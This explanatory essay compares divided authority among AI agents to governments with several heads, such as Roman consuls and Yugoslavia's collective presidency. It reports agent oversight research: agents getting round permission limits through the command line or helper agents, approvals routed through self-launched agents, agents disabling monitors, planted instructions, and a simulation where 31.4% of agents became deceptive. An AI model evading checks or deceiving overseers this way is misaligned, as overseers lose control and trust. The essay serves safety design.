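# Dividing authority among several AI agents: what governments with several heads can teach

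## Background: authority, AI agents and governments with several heads

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or making payments, as well as answering questions. Some proposals would divide authority to keep any one agent from gaining dangerous control, so that several agents or several human overseers must consent before anything serious happens. Governments have tried something similar since antiquity by giving the highest executive office to two or more people at once. Some of these governments lasted for centuries, while others fell within a few years. Their history is evidence on how often divided authority deadlocks, whether the people who share it collude, whether outsiders can tell whom to blame, and how long the division survives. But this evidence all comes from human officials, and AI agents differ from them in relevant ways.

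### Authority and what agents do with it

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as the power that a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources, such as files, passwords or bank accounts. An agent can sometimes do things that its permissions were meant to prevent. In the "Plan" setting of the coding tool OpenCode, for example, the agent may not use the ordinary function for editing files, but it can still use the command line and hand work to other agents that edit files freely. Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about every outcome on their list that an agent in the normal "Build" setting could. Safety depends on what an agent is able to do, so banning one route to an outcome does little while another route stays open.

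An agent gets its abilities from the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools its operator has connected, observes the result and repeats. The operator therefore gives the agent authority each time they connect a tool.

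Companies have connected many AI agents. At the consumer-goods company Unilever, five agents read, check and enter orders that arrive as emails, PDFs or photographs of paper forms. Each order takes about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). The benefits consultancy WTW uses agents to pass employees' insurance choices to 160 outside vendors, with people still signing off, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026). Teams of agents that deliberate with one another were still uncommon in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted firms about their practices. The main exception was programming, where one agent launched several others to work on parts of a task in parallel.

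AI agents are improving fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to an article on that work, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best agents can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They do worse on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets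 for its employees.

### Why one agent, or one commander, might gain too much control

An agent with access to a company's email, purchasing, accounts and payment systems can create a supplier record, approve that supplier's invoice and release the money. Finance departments have long given those steps to different people. PYMNTS, in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), warned that such an agent can combine under one identity powers that decades of financial controls had kept separate, and ranked this above the risk that the agent makes things up.

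In that case the company loses money. An agent that runs an AI developer's servers could do more harm by switching off the software that monitors it or altering the training of the next model. It would not need to be malicious in any human sense. Training may have left it with aims that its developer never intended, an attacker may have planted instructions in a document that it reads, or it may just be wrong. In each case, the agent can do the damage without anyone else's agreement.

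A separate worry is that one person could command many agents. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse an order, leak it or delay carrying it out. Agents that obey whoever operates them would remove that dependence. This argument rests more on the history of human power than on anything agents have done so far, but it is already common for one organisation to set the objectives and permissions of every agent and control the network on which they run. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. Splitting authority among those agents would not restrain the head of the organisation, who could rewrite the rules for all of them, so any restraint would have to come from other people or from agents that answer to other people.

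### The proposal in its simplest form

The basic idea is a rule of concurrence, under which an action needs the consent of more than one holder of authority. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a bank that owes a client compensation. An agent called the case handler deals with the complaint. If it has no access to payments, the client goes unpaid. If it has full access, it can pay the client, but it can also pay someone else by mistake or because an attacker prompted it to. When authority is divided, the case handler can only request a payment, and a second agent, the payment reviewer, can only approve one. The bank can still compensate its clients, but neither agent can move money alone. The same rule would work for a software release, where one agent writes the change and another approves it before it reaches users.

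Accountants call this separation of duties, and firms have begun to apply it to agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft guidance that recommends using several agents where a compliance rule requires a boundary. In the guidance's example, one agent at a financial firm prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also relays an objection from industry that a clerk cannot approve their own request, but an agent can get the same effect by routing the request through another agent. If agents may approve one another freely, requiring a second approval may add no protection.

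Concurrence is attractive because no single agent has to be trustworthy. The agents only have to avoid failing on the same occasion and in the same direction. This is a weaker demand, but how much weaker depends on how alike the agents are. What the approver has to decide also matters. Agents are good at checkable tasks, such as matching an invoice to an order. Deciding whether a software release is safe takes judgement, and the results from METR and Epoch are less reassuring for tasks of that kind.

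### Collegial executives

A collegial executive is a government in which two or more people of roughly equal rank hold the highest executive office. An ordinary cabinet falls outside the definition, because its members usually depend on the confidence of a prime minister or president. The cases that come up most often are these:

- Rome, where two consuls served together for a year at a time, by tradition from 509 BC, and each could block the other;
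- France under the Directory, a body of five that governed from 1795 until Napoleon's coup in 1799;
- Switzerland, which has had a Federal Council of seven since 1848;
- Uruguay, where a council shared the executive with a president from 1919 to 1933 and held it alone from 1952 to 1967;
- Yugoslavia, whose collective presidency existed in law from 1971 and governed in practice from Tito's death in 1980 until 1991.

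The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of such bodies in the early twentieth century. He treated collegiality as a way to limit authority by removing its "monocratic" character, its attachment to one person. He saw two main historical forms. Under mutual veto, several officials each hold the whole of an office and any of them can stop what another does, as the consuls could. Under joint decision, which Weber thought typical of modern times, an act is valid only if several people have cooperated in it, by majority or by unanimity. The bank with a case handler and a reviewer uses joint decision. If the case handler could pay on its own and the reviewer could only halt a payment, the bank would be closer to mutual veto. If the reviewer crashes and stops responding, no payment can go out under joint decision, but the case handler can still pay under mutual veto.

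Weber granted that collegial bodies weigh decisions more thoroughly than a single chief does, but he thought they also decide more slowly, make less consistent policy and blur responsibility, which in large bodies "disappears almost entirely". He did not apply the criticism of slowness to mutual veto, presumably because each official can act at once until a colleague objects. He expected collegial bodies to give way to single heads. He observed that where events called for speed, one member tended to rise above the rest, as prime ministers had risen above their cabinets, and he judged that one-person direction had prevailed permanently in modern administration. His forecast was at least too sweeping, since Switzerland, which he himself used as an example, still has no single head of government a century later.

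Weber also explained why people set up such bodies. Sometimes groups that were once independent combine, and each demands a share of power. This fits Yugoslavia, where the republics and provinces had seats. Sometimes people fear a strong man, which is how Weber explained Switzerland. Proposals for AI agents rest almost entirely on that fear. The payment reviewer represents no province or party that would protest if the bank quietly dropped it.

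Two well-known politicians took opposite sides on whether a state should have several heads. José Batlle y Ordóñez, twice president of Uruguay, campaigned for a council because he feared what a single president could become. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft Constitution of the United States in 1788, argued that several executives might quarrel and then avoid responsibility by blaming one another.

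Neither was arguing about the separation of legislature, executive and courts, which is another way to limit power. That separation gives different functions to different bodies, whereas a collegial executive puts several people in charge of the same function. The United States, for example, has separate branches but only one president. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a similar separation of branches for AI, in which agents write the rules for each task, software carries the tasks out, and humans judge the results. Programs on a blockchain link the three. The bank's two agents also have different jobs, but both jobs are part of carrying out a single payment, so they form a divided executive.

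### When a lesson from government carries over

A historical lesson applies to AI systems when the conditions that produced it also hold among them. Checking this requires identifying the mechanism behind the lesson, listing the conditions that mechanism depends on, and looking for those conditions in the AI system.

The consuls' veto is an example. Its lesson might be that a colleague with equal power restrains an ambitious official, because the colleague notices the overreach and has reasons of their own to stop it. This works only if the ambitious consul cannot create a colleague, the colleague would lose something by going along, and there is time to object. If an AI agent can launch a second agent and send it the request for approval, the first condition fails and the lesson does not apply. If the operator appoints the reviewer and the agent handling the case cannot create or instruct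 one, the first condition holds and the other two still need checking. The lesson may therefore apply to one system and not to another built on the same model.

Some office practices should transfer to AI agents without much trouble. Reid and colleagues include separation of duties, narrow permissions and audit trails among these. Other practices depend on facts about people that are not true of agents.

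The clearest of these differences is that agents can be copied. An operator can start a hundred agents from one specification, and Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then repeats across all of them, unlike in a workforce of people who think for themselves. The number of agents is also partly a matter of convention, since a developer can build one agent out of separate components for setting goals, planning and acting. So even when a rule requires approval from several agents, their approvals may all reflect the same opinion.

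Agents that are not copies may still share much of their training. Officials can also share a background, though to a lesser degree. Weber noted that Roman senators and magistrates came from the same social class, and he thought this helped the Senate dominate magistrates it was formally only advising. But people with a common upbringing still have their own interests and memories, and two agents built on one model may have no such differences.

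Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents before any human can step in, and that agents overwhelm oversight designed for a human pace. But the same speed lets two agents exchange objections in seconds, so Weber's complaint about slow decisions applies much less to agents, except when a person has to sign off.

Officials also have careers, reputations and limited lives. A consul had reason to be careful because he left office after a year and went back to living among the people he had governed. An agent has no such prospect. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and legal liability do not deter agents, and an agent's identity may last only as long as one task. Officials' deaths and retirements periodically reopen the question of who rules, but agents do not age, so nothing equivalent happens unless an operator sets an expiry date.

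The last difference favours the designers of AI systems. Developers can inspect an agent's logs, run it through the same decision a thousand times, and retrain it if they dislike the result. The drafters of a constitution could not test a consul this way before the election. But a developer who can do this to both the case handler and the reviewer can also make them agree, so dividing authority between the two agents does not limit the developer's own authority.

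## Ways to divide authority, and how to measure the division

Two agents can share authority in several ways, and the differences matter more than the number of agents. Most arrangements, in governments and in software, combine five forms:

- By task: each holder of authority does a different kind of work. One agent writes code and another releases it.
- By territory or domain: each holder does the same kind of work in a different place. One agent manages the servers in Frankfurt and another manages those in Singapore.
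- By turns: one holder at a time has the initiative, and it passes to the next on a schedule.
- By mutual veto: any holder can act alone, and any other holder can stop the act.
- By quorum: an act needs the approval of at least k of the n holders, such as two of three. Unanimity is the case where k equals n.

Only a quorum rule with a k of two or more always requires concurrence. Under division by territory or by turns, each holder acts alone within a place or a period, which limits the damage one holder can do but doesn't require anyone else to agree. Under mutual veto, a holder can act unless a colleague notices and objects in time.

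When authority is divided by task, each party may be able to act alone or may need another's consent. Devereaux's *How to Roman Republic 101, Part IIIb* explains that Greek cities usually divided a king's religious, judicial and military powers among different officials. An official who commanded troops did not need a judge's consent to give an order. The bank's case handler and payment reviewer also have different tasks, but neither can pay a client alone. People call both arrangements "separation of duties", although only the bank's requires another party's consent.

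### The Roman consuls

Unlike the Greeks, who split up their kings' power, Rome gave each of its two consuls full *imperium*, the power to lead armies and judge disputes. Devereaux describes *imperium* as a single thing that several people could hold but nobody could divide. Each consul could also block the other by saying *veto*, "I forbid", but only in person, so a consul determined to obstruct his colleague had to follow him around.

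Two people with full power over the same things will tend to conflict, and the Romans had two ways of preventing this. In the city the consuls took turns. The *fasces*, bundles of rods that symbolised the power to punish, went to one consul for a month and then to the other. According to Webb's *Collegiality and Religious Authority in the Roman Republic* (2022), the consul without them kept his veto but could not normally start public business by himself. Outside the city the consuls usually separated. Each took an army of about 20,000 men and a *provincia*, a word that first meant a task and later a territory. In *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire*, the historian Drogula considers the *provincia* the main device for keeping commanders from interfering with each other. A 2016 review of the book largely agrees, though the reviewer thinks that differences of rank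 also played a part.

Taking turns restrained a consul more when his business took longer. Webb notes that a bill which one consul presented in his own month often needed his colleague's support in the next month, after the *fasces* had changed hands. But a military commander could take a decisive step in a single day. In 216 BC the consuls Varro and Paullus combined their armies against Hannibal and commanded on alternate days. According to Livy, on one of his days Varro led the army across a river to fight at Cannae without consulting Paullus, who disapproved but followed. Rome suffered one of its worst defeats there.

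A commander whose turn lasts one day can fight a whole battle before handing over command. An AI agent could likewise complete nearly any action within any turn that an operator is likely to set. Rotating control among agents would therefore restrain them very little, unless each action also had to wait until the next agent took over.

The age of these arrangements is uncertain. The surviving accounts of the early Republic were written centuries later, and Drogula doubts that Rome had two equal consuls from the start. Another historian, Simpson, argues that Julius Caesar introduced the alternation of the *fasces* in 59 BC and that later writers projected it back onto the earlier Republic. Webb rejects this and thinks the alternation helped make shared power workable. The dispute doesn't affect how the arrangement worked, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that it worked for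 nearly five centuries.

### A check or an insurance policy

Historians also disagree about why Rome wanted a second consul. Webb reports that modern scholars have mostly seen him as a check, whose veto kept power from accumulating in one person. Devereaux agrees, writing that the Romans worried a consul might usurp the state, so they insisted on exactly two and gave each the means to stop the other.

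Andrew Lintott argued that the second consul was less a check than an "insurance policy" against a colleague's death, absence or illness. Consuls led armies, fell ill, and spent more time away as Rome expanded. With two of them, one could usually keep governing. Webb finds this convincing, without denying that the check existed, and cites Livy on the officials who governed in place of consuls in some early years. Livy wrote that Rome elected six of them so that it would still have enough magistrates if any fell ill.

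When a consul died, Rome elected another at once. This fits both readings, since it restored both the check and the insurance. The interval before the election is more informative, because the survivor kept his powers and could hold the election himself. Livy says that Publicola, a consul in the Republic's first year, passed several laws before holding that election so that he alone would get the credit. A consul could also act unchecked while his colleague was alive, because one who was away with his army could not veto anything in Rome. The check therefore worked only when both consuls were in the same place, but a single available consul was enough for the insurance. On this evidence Lintott seems to be right about most of the consuls' year, particularly once Rome was fighting overseas.

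Many scholars have concluded that Rome had two censors because the Romans did not trust anyone to hold the office alone. The censors, elected every few years, counted the citizens and revised the membership of the Senate. If one died, the other had to resign, and Rome elected a new pair. This would be a strange rule if the second censor was there as a backup.

Livy gave another explanation, that the Romans came to think it unlucky to replace a dead censor because they had done so in 393 BC and the Gauls captured the city before the next census. Webb thinks the reason was procedural. Colleagues had to be elected under the same auspices, the religious signs that made a magistrate's acts legitimate. A surviving consul could give a new colleague the same auspices by presiding over his election. Censors could not hold elections, so the only way to get two censors under the same auspices was to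 elect both afresh. If Webb is right, the rule is poor evidence of what the Romans wanted from a second censor, but under either explanation one death stopped the census.

The censors also show that a small change can turn a veto into a quorum. By custom, one censor could expel a senator unless his colleague opposed it. In 58 BC the tribune Clodius passed a law requiring both censors to condemn the senator, which made the quorum two of two. Rome repealed the law in 52 BC. Two years later the censor Appius Claudius expelled a large number of senators. His colleague Piso disagreed but wanted to avoid a quarrel, so he made no formal objection, and the expulsions stood. Under Clodius's law, the senators would have kept their seats because Piso had not condemned them.

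### The same ambiguity among agents

A company can add a second payment agent in two ways. If the new agent has the same access to the bank account as the old one, payments continue when one of them crashes. If the new agent has to approve what the old one proposes, a crash stops payments, but an attacker who has fooled only one agent can't take any money. Chen and colleagues call the first arrangement authority replication, which adds an agent that can do the same thing alone, and the second authority separation, which adds an agent whose consent becomes necessary.

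In their terms, Lintott's consul is an example of replication, and the censors under Clodius's law are an example of separation. The distinction matters for safety because replication increases risk. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of trying to send money to a thief, having two agents that could each send it alone would raise the risk to about 2%, while requiring both to agree would cut it to 0.01%. An operator cannot tell which of these systems they have from the number of agents or their job titles.

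### How AuthorityLens measures the division

Chen and colleagues' method, AuthorityLens, starts with a list of outcomes. An outcome is a result, such as "the compensation reaches the client's account," rather than the use of a particular tool. Requesting the payment and approving it contribute to that outcome.

The next step is to identify which groups of people and agents could bring about each outcome under the system's rules. A group is a minimal sufficient coalition if it can bring about the outcome but could not if any one member left. In the bank with a payment reviewer, the only such coalition for the payment is the case handler and the reviewer together. If the handler could pay directly, the handler alone would be a minimal sufficient coalition, and the pair would not, because the reviewer would be unnecessary.

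A system changes as it runs, for example when one agent launches another. AuthorityLens therefore gathers the coalitions from every state that a given group of settings allows. If an agent can bring about an outcome alone in even one of those states, the outcome counts as needing only one party.

From the coalitions come three measures. Let X be the list of outcomes and R the outcomes on it that at least one coalition can bring about. System Authority is the share of the list that is possible at all:

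v = |R| / |X|

Authority Separation is the average number of parties that must act together. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, then

m̄ = (1/|R|) · Σ m(x), summed over the outcomes in R.

Principal Authority belongs to one person or agent, p. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest coalition for x that includes p, then

a(p) = (1/|X|) · Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over the outcomes in X.

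So p scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 for one that needs a partner, 1/3 for one that needs two, and 0 for one where p belongs to no minimal coalition.

Chen and colleagues' bank example has only one outcome, the payment. A second outcome makes the averages easier to follow, so suppose the list also includes reading the client's file, which a case handler can do alone and a reviewer cannot do.

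| Design of the bank | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler's score | Other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case handler cannot pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | no other agent |
| The case handler can pay alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | no other agent |
| The case handler requests, a reviewer approves | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two case handlers can each pay alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving the case handler access to payments doubles System Authority to 1, because the bank can now do both things on the list. Requiring a reviewer for payments leaves System Authority at 1 but raises Authority Separation to 1.5, the average of one party for reading and two for paying. The case handler's score falls to (1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75. If the bank instead adds a second case handler with full access, both handlers score 1 and Authority Separation stays at 1.

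Chen and colleagues deliberately chose scores that are not shares of a fixed total. A standard index of voting power would divide one unit of power among the members, so adding a second case handler would seem to halve the power of the first, even though the first can still empty the account.

### What the measurements found

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, and OpenCode. Their list has 599 outcomes in 46 categories, from reading private files and stopping programs to granting access, deploying software and changing business records. Under their strict definitions, replacing a password or key counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. They studied the source code of fixed versions of the agents and ran the operations in controlled environments. They supplied the reviewers' approvals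 themselves, so they tested whether a system needed an approval, not whether a reviewer would have been wise to give it.

| Tool and setting | Outcomes possible | Need one party | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, AI reviewer approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
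| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
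| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with AI reviewer | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 |

Codex's Full Access setting mainly changes who has to agree to an outcome. It adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible. With approvals on, the main agent can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes (53%) alone. With Full Access, it can bring about all of them alone, and its Principal Authority rises from 0.764 to 1. A user who turns on Full Access mainly gives up their own part in the decision, which is worth 0.233 in the approval setting.

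OpenCode's Plan and Build settings allow the same outcomes and divide authority identically, because no outcome on the list requires the user in either setting. Gemini's Plan setting cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. The word "Plan" therefore means very different amounts of restriction in the two products, and a buyer could not tell this from the menus.

Gemini's AI reviewer is the clearest case of separation. Turning it on leaves the number of possible outcomes unchanged but makes the reviewer necessary for all but 11 of them. The effect is largest in the Yolo setting, where the agent almost never has to ask the user. There, the main agent's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468 when the reviewer is turned on, and the reviewer scores 0.450. In the Default setting, 473 outcomes need the agent, the user and the reviewer together.

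The helper agents that these tools launch mostly replicate the main agent. Each copy that Codex's main agent starts has the same score as the original. As with the bank, job titles are a poor guide to what an agent can do. In OpenCode, a helper whose job is to explore code can bring about all 537 outcomes alone, just as the main agent can. Among Gemini's helpers, one matches the main agent in most settings, another can do little more than read files, and a third can bring about none of the outcomes on the list.

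Adding Codex's AI reviewer separates authority over some outcomes and replicates it over others. The reviewer approves the main agent's requests, but it can also bring about 134 of the outcomes on its own, most of which consist of reading data. Designers who add a reviewer would benefit from checking what else it can do.

### What the measurements leave out

AuthorityLens counts a reviewer as a full party no matter how carefully the reviewer works. It gives Codex's two approval settings the same numbers, although a person reviews in one and an AI model in the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a report by the AI developer Anthropic that people accept most of the permission requests they see. If a user approves everything, one party can in practice produce an outcome that formally requires two.

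The list also gives every outcome equal weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as shutting down a service. An operator could assign different weights. A harder problem is that researchers may overlook a way to reach an outcome. An overlooked route can only mean that more outcomes are possible than they found, or that fewer parties are needed, so missing one makes a system appear safer than it is.

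The method does not record vetoes. If it were applied to the consuls, each would count as a coalition of one, because either could carry out most business alone as long as his colleague did not object. The result would be pure replication, which captures the insurance Lintott describes but misses the check each consul had on the other. Many oversight systems for agents rely on vetoes, such as a monitor that can halt an action already under way. To describe these systems, one would need to record separately who can stop each outcome and how long they have to do it. A consul had to be present to use his veto, and an automated monitor is always present, so vetoes may work better for AI agents than they did for the Romans, provided that the monitor is fast enough and the action is slow enough to interrupt.

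### Three-branch designs

Chen and colleagues measured products that people already use, while two papers from the NetX Foundation propose systems that would divide authority much more thoroughly. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (March 2026), Ruan argued that current agents plan their work, carry it out and judge the result themselves, and called this a "Logic Monopoly". Ruan proposes splitting each job among three branches. Legislation sets the job's terms and limits. Execution does the work inside protected hardware. Adjudication checks the output before the system releases it or does anything irreversible.

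*AgentCity* develops the idea for agents that belong to different owners, where no single operator can dictate the rules. It divides authority among agents, software and human judges, using nearly every form of division. Any working agent may propose a plan if at least five agents sponsor it. After up to three rounds of discussion, the agents rank all the options, and the vote counts only if at least 60% of them take part. The winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. A program then checks the winning plan against a constitution that humans wrote and agents cannot change.

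Agents bid for the resulting work. The agent that gets a task must lock in a record of what it did before anyone evaluates the work, so that nobody can invent the record afterwards. If monitoring software detects unusual behaviour, it freezes the task, which amounts to a veto. The case then goes to a human panel with a quorum of at least five. No panel member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, so members also take turns to some extent. The agent's owner puts down a deposit and bears any penalties.

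The two designs place human consent at different points. In Ruan's design, adjudication comes before any irreversible action, so it is a form of concurrence. In *AgentCity*, people step in mostly after an alarm or when they review the record, so the system depends more on the software's power to stop actions.

Both papers cite tests of the problem but not of the remedy. Ruan reports a benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time, and a simulated economy in which 31.4% of the agents became deceptive. Other researchers measured those rates in systems without three branches, so the results are a reason to try something but not evidence that this design would help. Ruan also follows an international financial settlement through the proposed system, and calls this a "design-level" case study. Because the design relies on the foundation's own blockchain and token, tests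 by outsiders are more important than usual.

*AgentCity* proposes a detailed experiment in which 200 agents would work for 200 rounds in an economy with a shared pool of resources. It would compare four arrangements, ranging from no rules to the full three-branch system. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare one finished project a failure. They predict that agents will complete more than 80% of their projects under the full system and fewer than 40% without rules. They also expect the full system to detect at least 80% of secret voting blocs with five or more members. The design does not yet specify the main language model. It also replaces the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules, so even a complete success would reveal little about how well people would judge.

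The paper lists eight assumptions on which its guarantees depend, including that most of the human judges act competently and in good faith. If the judges are compromised and most of the agents are hostile, the agents will pass harmful rules, the software will enforce them, and no defence will remain. The design also takes for granted that four "clerk" agents are trustworthy. These agents register the participants, run the discussions, supply the evidence and turn approved plans into code.

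Researchers could test much of the separation without simulating an economy. They could list outcomes such as "a rule takes effect that no majority approved" or "an agent receives payment for work it did not do", and look for the smallest coalition that can cause each one. They could start with the clerks. A later step in the design compares the final code with the approved plan, so the clerk that writes the code may well be unable to change a rule alone. The clerk that supplies the evidence faces no comparable check before the vote, and may be able to influence what the other agents approve without appearing in any coalition.

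## Deadlock

When a bank requires a second approval for every payment, it lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk that a client never gets money the bank owes them. AuthorityLens counts the parties that must agree, but this count doesn't show how often they will reach agreement.

A deadlock is a failure to decide because nobody can get the required consent. To the client, it looks the same as three other situations, because no money arrives in any of the four.

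Delay can look like deadlock when consent is only late. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for three models on competition mathematics problems. The fastest took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest 370.6, so a group that waits for every model spends most of its time waiting. A technical failure can also look like deadlock. The reviewer may have crashed, or sent an answer that the payment software can't read. In either case no agent has refused, and a restart may be enough.

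Deliberate refusal is hard to tell from deadlock. A reviewer who turns down a fraudulent payment has made a decision, and the bank is better off for it. Refusal becomes deadlock when the question still needs an answer and no answer can get enough consent. If the case handler and the reviewer agree that the bank owes the client something, but the reviewer rejects every amount the handler proposes, they are deadlocked.

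Computer scientists use "deadlock" more narrowly, for a circle of parties who each wait for the next. The standard example is a round table of philosophers with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two forks to eat, so if they all pick up the fork on their left at once and none lets go, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts AI agents in this position. With five agents acting at once and sending no messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, while agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes, with or without further training.

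These agents had nothing to disagree about, and changes in procedure were enough to prevent deadlock. Gemini's deadlock rate fell to zero when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move, although a single round barely helped. It also fell to zero when an instruction fixed which fork each agent reached for first. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also counted episodes that ran out of time as deadlocks, so their figures include some delay. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of episodes even when the agents took turns, largely because it kept choosing to wait.

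### Why more vetoes allow fewer changes

Most political deadlocks involve disagreement. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) used the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A veto player can be one person, such as a president, or a body that decides by majority, such as a chamber of parliament. Tsebelis argued that change becomes less likely as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move apart, and as the members of each body become more united.

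Suppose a company lets its agents spend up to $50 without asking, and any manager with a veto can block a change to that limit. The head of sales wants $70, so she accepts any limit between $50 and $90, since each is closer to $70 than the current one is. The head of operations wants $60, so he accepts anything between $50 and $70. If only these two have vetoes, they can agree on any limit between $50 and $70. The head of security wants $40, so she accepts only limits between $30 and $50. If she also has a veto, the limit stays at $50, although all three managers would prefer a different one.

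In general, if the status quo is s and a veto player's preferred point is x, that player accepts a proposal y when

|y − x| < |s − x|.

In political science, the winset is the set of proposals that every veto player accepts. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but not enlarge it. A manager who wanted $65 would leave it unchanged, because she would accept everything that sales and operations both accept. An added veto therefore matters only if its holder would reject something the others all accept. Apart from their random errors, ten copies of an agent with the same instructions are close to a single veto player.

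Unity inside a body matters because a proposer needs only a majority of its members. If they disagree among themselves, the proposer can look for a different majority on each proposal, which it can't do if they vote together as a disciplined party.

As *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains, the usual model assumes that a proposal will pass if it improves on the status quo for every veto player. This leaves a gap, because somebody still has to make the proposal.

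### What a higher quorum costs

Reviewers who all want the same thing can still block one another by mistake. If each of n reviewers independently approves an action with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve is

P = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

Suppose three reviewers each independently pass 10% of harmful actions and refuse 10% of good ones. Under a two-of-three rule, a harmful action passes if exactly two reviewers approve it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation with a 90% chance of approval gives the share of good actions that pass.

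| Rule | Harmful actions passed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers lets through fewer harmful actions and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single reviewer. Unanimity is safer still, but it blocks more than a quarter of the good actions. Whether the added safety justifies this depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the two-of-three rule passes 0.28 of them on average and blocks about 280 good ones. Unanimity passes 0.01 and blocks about 2,700. Switching to unanimity therefore blocks about 9,000 more good actions for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be reasonable for commands that could erase a company's backups, but it is hardly reasonable for paying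 invoices.

Unanimity blocks fewer good actions if people can resubmit what the reviewers have blocked. If the reviewers judged each submission afresh, unanimity with up to three attempts would pass 0.3% of harmful actions and block 2% of good ones, both lower rates than under a two-of-three rule. But real reviewers tend to refuse again for the same reasons, and an attacker may try more than three times. The formula also assumes that reviewers err independently, which is doubtful for agents built on the same model.

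### Yugoslavia's presidency in 1991

Yugoslavia's collective presidency had eight members, one from each of the six republics and one from each of Serbia's two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina. A decision needed five votes. The chair passed to a different member each year.

By 1991 the members' governments disagreed deeply. *The Transformation of Yugoslav Politics* describes an earlier feud in which the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević called Slovenia a "lackey" of Western Europe and questioned its right to speak about Kosovo. In February 1991 Slovenia announced legal steps towards secession and joined Croatia in boycotting talks on the federation's future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslavia Near Collapse as Talks Break Down*.

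The presidency could still act. On 9 March, after police and demonstrators clashed in Belgrade, its members voted by telephone on whether to send in the army. The Slovene and Croatian members opposed it, but the others approved, and the army was on the streets that evening. Within days the chairman, Borisav Jović of Serbia, asked for a nationwide state of emergency but got no more than four votes. He resigned on 15 March, saying he would not go along with decisions that were breaking up the country, according to the Roanoke Times' *Yugoslavian Leader Resigns* (1991).

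On 15 May the chair was due to pass to the Croatian member, Stipe Mesić. The handover was normally a formality. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Serbia and its two provinces voted against him and Montenegro's delegate abstained, so he got only four of the five votes he needed. This left Yugoslavia without a head of state or a commander of its armed forces.

In March, Jović failed to get the emergency powers he wanted because too few of his colleagues agreed, which is how a check on power should work. The vote in May was a real deadlock, because the country needed someone in the chair and no candidate could get five votes.

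The rule required only a bare majority, five of the eight members, but this was hard to reach because the members had split into two groups of about four. Each group could block the other and neither could act alone, so in practice a decision needed the agreement of both. Deadlock was also more likely because an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, and because the rotation needed a vote instead of happening automatically. If a majority of the votes cast had been enough, Mesić would have won by four to three.

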